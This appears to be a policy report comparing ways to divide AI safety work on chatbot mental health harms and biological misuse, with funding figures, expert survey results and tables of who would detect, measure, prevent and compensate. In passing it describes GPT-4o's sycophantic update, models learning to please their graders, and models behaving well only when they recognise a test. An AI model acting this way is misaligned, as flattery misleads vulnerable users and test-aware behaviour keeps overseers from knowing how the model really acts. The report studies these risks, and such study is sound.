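Auditors checking how a chatbot handles mental health most need information that belongs to its users. Someone who told ChatGPT about a suicide plan did not agree to let an auditor read it, and removing the person's name may not hide their identity if the conversation mentions a workplace, an illness and a small town. Auditors can avoid this problem by using simulated users or summaries of real conversations, such as the data set that Transluce released on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

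To check a developer's claims, an auditor would have to draw its own random sample from all conversations, including those the developer's software had not flagged. The developer's own summary is not enough, because it leaves out any cases the software missed. The auditor could draw and review the sample on the developer's computers, with names removed and no way to copy the text, and take away only the totals.

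The sample would need to be large. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include only about 15 of them. An auditor could use software to search a much larger sample, as long as it was not the developer's own, and have clinicians read only the conversations it flagged. Some users would reasonably object even to that. A developer could ask for consent, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone in the middle of a delusion may be unable to give it.

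## How is the work divided now, and how should it be?

Outsiders cannot tell how the whole effort to guard against AI harms is divided, because developers have revealed so little about their safety staff and spending. Governments have published some figures for their own testers.

### Who has the money and the staff?

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for research grants. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spread the new money evenly over three years, the institute would have about £106 million a year.

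Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is much smaller. Congress allotted it $10 million for 2026, though Third Way put its budget at $15 million. The British institute's budget is nearly six times the higher figure, although most leading developers are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre in November as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. In January, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told Congress that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). A draft bill released in June would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Congress would have to pass the bill and then separately provide the money.

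The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. That number covers all the office's work, including promoting European AI, and the Commission does not appear to have published a separate budget for safety.

Independent evaluators have far less money. Fortune reported that AVERI, the auditing non-profit, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, about what the British institute receives in a month. Developers also pay for some outside research. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI act as intended and has more than £27 million in all. OpenAI's grants for research on AI and mental health totalled up to $2 million, less than a third of that pledge.

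| Organisation | Known money | Known staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised | More than 100 technical staff |
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million to $15 million a year | No public count found |
| EU AI Office | No separate safety budget found | More than 125, for all its work |
| Independent evaluators | No total; AVERI had raised $7.5 million | No total |
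| Leading developers | No comparable safety budgets found | No comparable counts found |

New public money in Britain is going more to biology than to mental health. The October package includes £165 million for AI and biosecurity, of which £100 million goes to a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the laboratory's backing at up to £300 million, but up to £200 million of that is credit for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which can't pay staff salaries. The security part of the package includes no equivalent funding for chatbot users' mental health. Hospitals and crisis lines already bear some of the cost of harm to these users, but nobody counts their spending as AI safety.

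The most important missing figures are the developers' own: how many staff work on biological misuse, how many work on distressed users, how many people read worrying chats, and how much computing power goes into safety tests. Developers could publish these figures now. Officials could also demand them, as the FTC and California's attorney general have already done with other information.

Any such count would need a common definition of safety staff. The same engineer may train a model both to refuse weapons requests and to handle spreadsheets, and a company could double its reported safety staff by renaming jobs.

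### Let developers lead

President Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves. Gabriel Weil defends a more demanding version, in which companies choose their own safeguards but pay for the harm they fail to prevent.

The best argument for relying on developers' own safety teams is that only the developer can see a conversation as it happens and change the model's next reply. OpenAI took days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, whereas Italy's privacy authority took two years to fine the maker of Replika.

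One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared developers with social media platforms. The expert accepted that people are responsible for the false stories they share, but called the platforms "the best point of intervention." Saeri and colleagues add that one model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into it can reduce several dangers at once.

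But a company that can fix a problem may not want to. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people. OpenAI's managers approved the GPT-4o update after the company's own testers had expressed doubts. Weil's version deals with this better than Trump's because it puts a price on the harm, though this works poorly for an attack that would do more damage than the company could pay for.

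The practical argument is also weaker for biological weapons, because much of an attacker's work happens where the developer cannot see it.

### Put outside authority first

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues for outside authority by distinguishing safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. In computing, security means enforcing a policy that its owner writes. Singhal thinks developers' safety frameworks mostly provide security, because each company chooses its own thresholds and decides when its safeguards are good enough. A law that makes companies follow these frameworks still lets them decide how much risk the public should accept.

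Suppose a company's framework requires a filter to stop 95% of dangerous test requests, and the filter stops 96%. The company has kept its promise, but the public never agreed that missing one request in 25 was acceptable. Singhal accepts that such safeguards can reduce real danger and objects mainly to the company setting the limit.

Singhal also worries that when a company or a law describes a failure as the model "going rogue", it draws attention and blame away from the people who chose the model's training data, rated its answers, wrote its principles and set its thresholds. An investigation of GPT-4o that looked only at the model's behaviour would have missed the staff's change to its rewards and the managers' decision to launch it.

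The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This fairly describes most claims about biological filters, but not every safety claim. Common Sense Media, for example, tested ChatGPT for Teens without being chosen by OpenAI. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns against relying on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

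An outside authority still needs competent staff and some independence. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, calls for the American government to start rebuilding its expertise now. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House also negotiates voluntary commitments with the companies whose models CAISI tests. A government tester may therefore hesitate to embarrass a politician, as a private auditor may hesitate to embarrass a client. Putting the government in charge would help most if the tester could publish its results without asking the White House.

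### Divide the work by task

Other writers would spread the work among several groups because no single safeguard stops every kind of harm. Hoffmann used more than 200 incidents to identify six ways AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems designed to hurt people, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on the systems themselves. The unintentional ones are AI errors, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from using a system in a particular setting even if it does not malfunction.

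Misuse, errors and integration harm call for different precautions. Security measures can reduce misuse, such as getting help with a biological weapon, but do nothing about integration harm. Better testing can reduce errors, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion, but it doesn't make human supervisors more attentive. An example of integration harm is a chatbot that answers every message sensibly but takes up all of a lonely user's evenings. A filter would find nothing to block in those chats, so a friend or a doctor may be more likely to notice the problem.

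Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from developers and government institutes. It recommends several layers of defence: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for the failures that get through. The contributors made preparing society a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

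The agenda's priorities for the two harms would require work from many groups. For biology, they include experiments on uplift, filters for training data, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from downloadable models, and worldwide screening of DNA orders. For mental health, they include better measures of sycophancy, monitoring to identify vulnerable people, and trials of chatbots' effects on real users with a gradual release, as for a new medicine. A developer could filter its training data without help, but it would need suppliers to screen DNA orders and would probably need clinicians to run a good trial.

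Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They want stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use these methods. But their agenda covers research and does not assign each task to a particular group.

The main weakness of dividing the work is the risk of what Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink", in which many people share responsibility and no one ends up holding it. If a teenager tells a chatbot about a suicide plan, the developer may count on the parents to respond, the parents on an alert that never arrives, and the regulator on the developer's published procedure. Each task therefore needs one named organisation that is accountable if the task is not done.

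### Leave near-term harms to outsiders

A developer could instead leave most near-term harms to journalists, courts and regulators, and have its safety researchers work on dangers that no outsider is watching. Nobody appears to have defended so strong a version of this position in print, but there is a good argument for it.

The value of one more researcher depends partly on how many people work on the problem. Families, reporters and state governments already watch how chatbots treat suicidal users. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, people outside the company may have no way of finding out. Casper and Mindermann call this behaviour a major challenge for safety testing and an early warning that people could lose control of AI.

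Suppose 20 teams study how chatbots answer distressed users, and two study whether models hide their behaviour during tests. If all the teams are equally productive, one more team would add 5% to the work on the first question and 50% to the work on the second. Nobody has published the real numbers, but it is plausible that more teams work on the first question than on the second.

The argument is much less plausible for biological misuse, which is also a near-term harm but one that outsiders see very little of. By the same reasoning, a developer that moves researchers away from mental health should keep them on biology. A developer that applied the argument consistently would sort harms by how well outsiders can observe them, regardless of when they might occur.

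#### Do the same skills and safeguards serve both?

Less is lost by moving researchers if their old work also helped with the new problem, and some of that work does. GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Researchers who worry about much more capable AI study the same fault, in which a model learns to satisfy whoever grades it instead of doing what its developer wanted. Sycophancy lets them study it in a model that people already use, with new examples every day.

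Casper and Mindermann's agenda shows a similar overlap. Its priorities for mental health and for biology both draw on its chapters about testing models, assessing their effects in the world and responding to incidents. Classifiers and account monitoring are also useful against both kinds of harm.

Someone who can design a good statistical test could work on either mental health harms or biological risks, but a psychiatrist cannot judge a virology protocol, and a virologist may not recognise mania. Many of the people who improved ChatGPT's replies in 2025 were clinicians, who would probably not have spent that time studying whether a model hides its abilities. So ending the mental health work would free only some of the people involved to work on other dangers.

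In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how separately AI ethics and AI safety researchers already work. AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate dangers from AI's capabilities. The study covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. An AI model scored each paper on how much it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two.

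By this measure, 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged it but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the fields, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. Many of the papers that did not engage had no reason to mention the other field, so the 95.4% figure does not mean that the same share of researchers are hostile or careless. The two fields still share several problems, including poor transparency, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance.

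Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that separate agendas can prevent pointless arguments. But they warn that a neat division of labour lets both fields overlook some problems and leads each to reinvent the other's methods. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could easily be overlooked this way, because it is a present harm that arises from how developers train their models.

A more basic problem with leaving mental health to outsiders is that their pressure achieves little if the developer has nobody left to retrain the model. A moderate version could avoid this by having outsiders do more of the testing and the developer's product engineers and clinicians make the fixes, so that only researchers with rarer skills would move.

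#### Does concern about one danger crowd out the other?

Some critics fear that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm it does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

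Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction theory, because the researchers assigned the headlines at random and the sample was large.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how companies and governments divide their work. Participants read only a few headlines, and a person can worry about two things at once, but a researcher cannot use the hours spent testing replies to suicidal users for other work. The experiments also mainly tested whether distant dangers distract from present ones, while the case for leaving near-term harms to outsiders depends on present harms distracting from distant ones.

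When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its launch tests for its most advanced models covered biological weapons but not sycophancy. But there is no sign that the biology tests used up the staff or money that a sycophancy test would have needed. Within days of withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add one, which suggests that it had overlooked the problem and had the resources to test for it all along.

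### What did 272 experts say about responsibility?

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They considered 24 risks, rating only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

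For each risk, the experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They also rated how vulnerable each group was.

| Group | Typical responsibility | Typical vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | Not summarised |
| Users and other affected people | 2–3 | 4–5 |

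The experts therefore assign most of the responsibility to groups that would suffer less of the harm. Saeri and colleagues note that the same is true of aviation and medicines, where manufacturers and regulators have to prevent the dangers that passengers and patients face. Those industries have compulsory standards and liability to make the responsible parties act, but Saeri and colleagues find that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI.

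These ratings count against leaving near-term harms mainly to the public. One expert argued that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so blaming them would add to the harm. But developers and governments scored equally high, so the ratings do not show which should lead. Some experts put developers first because they design the models, while another thought governments had "extreme responsibility", even more than companies. Saeri and colleagues think such disagreement is largely about values and that more data would not resolve it.

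The experts gave a single rating for responsibility, although Saeri and colleagues had defined it as a mixture of duty, ability and causal influence. A developer could therefore score 5 for having caused a problem, and a government could score 5 for having a duty to solve it. The list of groups had no separate category for journalists or independent evaluators. The researchers did not ask which safeguards work. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts.

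The study is less informative about mental health than about weapons. The category closest to mental health, overreliance and unsafe use, ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only twentieth for severity. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among the experts' concerns and near the top for severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity scale suited sudden disasters better than gradual ones, so the low severity rank is weak evidence that dependence on chatbots matters little.

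Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers and governments should keep primary responsibility and that other groups should add protection without replacing them. They also see a danger that both could fail at the same time, because competition tempts developers to cut corners and to lobby for weaker rules. That is a reason to keep some testing and reporting independent of both.

### Who would do which task?

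The positions differ more about who should judge the work than about who should do it. For mental health, they all require the developer to change the model, since nobody else can, but they differ on who should measure the results and decide what is good enough. For biological weapons, they also differ on who should prevent attacks, because DNA suppliers and the police can stop some attackers whom a developer never sees.

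The largest gap is in compensation. Families have won settlements from a chatbot company, but no special arrangement exists to pay the victims of a biological attack that an AI model made possible.

The writers discussed here do not cover all six tasks, and many of the assignments below therefore extend their arguments. The last column gives the moderate version of the proposal to leave near-term harms to outsiders, in which developers keep enough staff to maintain their safeguards.

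**Help with biological weapons**

| Task | Who does it now | Developers lead | Outside authority first | Divide by task | Leave it to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Developers, some DNA suppliers, police | Developers | Security agencies, with compulsory reports from developers | Developers watch accounts; suppliers watch orders | Police and DNA suppliers |
| Measuring | Developers, government testers, researchers | Developers | Government testers | Government testers, with access from developers | Government testers and universities |
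| Setting limits | Mostly developers, within EU and state rules | Developers | Legislators and regulators | Regulators, with technical advice from developers | Regulators |
| Preventing | Developers and some DNA suppliers | Developers | Developers and suppliers, under binding rules | Developers for models; suppliers for DNA | Suppliers and police; developers maintain existing filters |
| Responding | Developers close accounts; governments handle attacks | Developers close accounts and alert police | Governments direct both | Developers for accounts; governments for attacks | Governments |
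| Compensating | Courts, with no special fund | Developers, if made liable | Compulsory insurance and a public fund | Developers up to a limit; governments beyond it | Courts and governments |

**Damage to users' mental health**

| Task | Who does it now | Developers lead | Outside authority first | Divide by task | Leave it to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Developers, families, clinicians, journalists | Developers | Regulators, through compulsory incident reports | Developers in chats; families and clinicians elsewhere | Families, clinicians and journalists |
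| Measuring | Developers, non-profits, universities | Developers | Accredited evaluators with a right of access | Evaluators and clinicians, using developers' data | Non-profits and universities |
| Setting limits | Mostly developers, with some state laws | Developers | Legislators and regulators | Regulators, advised by clinicians | Regulators and courts |
| Preventing | Developers | Developers | Developers, under binding standards | Developers | Developers' product staff, under outside pressure |
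| Responding | Crisis services, families, developers | Developers alert families and refer users | Crisis services, with compulsory referrals | Developers refer; crisis services help | Crisis services and families |
| Compensating | Developers, through settlements | Developers, if made liable | Courts, backed by compulsory insurance | Courts decide; developers and insurers pay | Courts |
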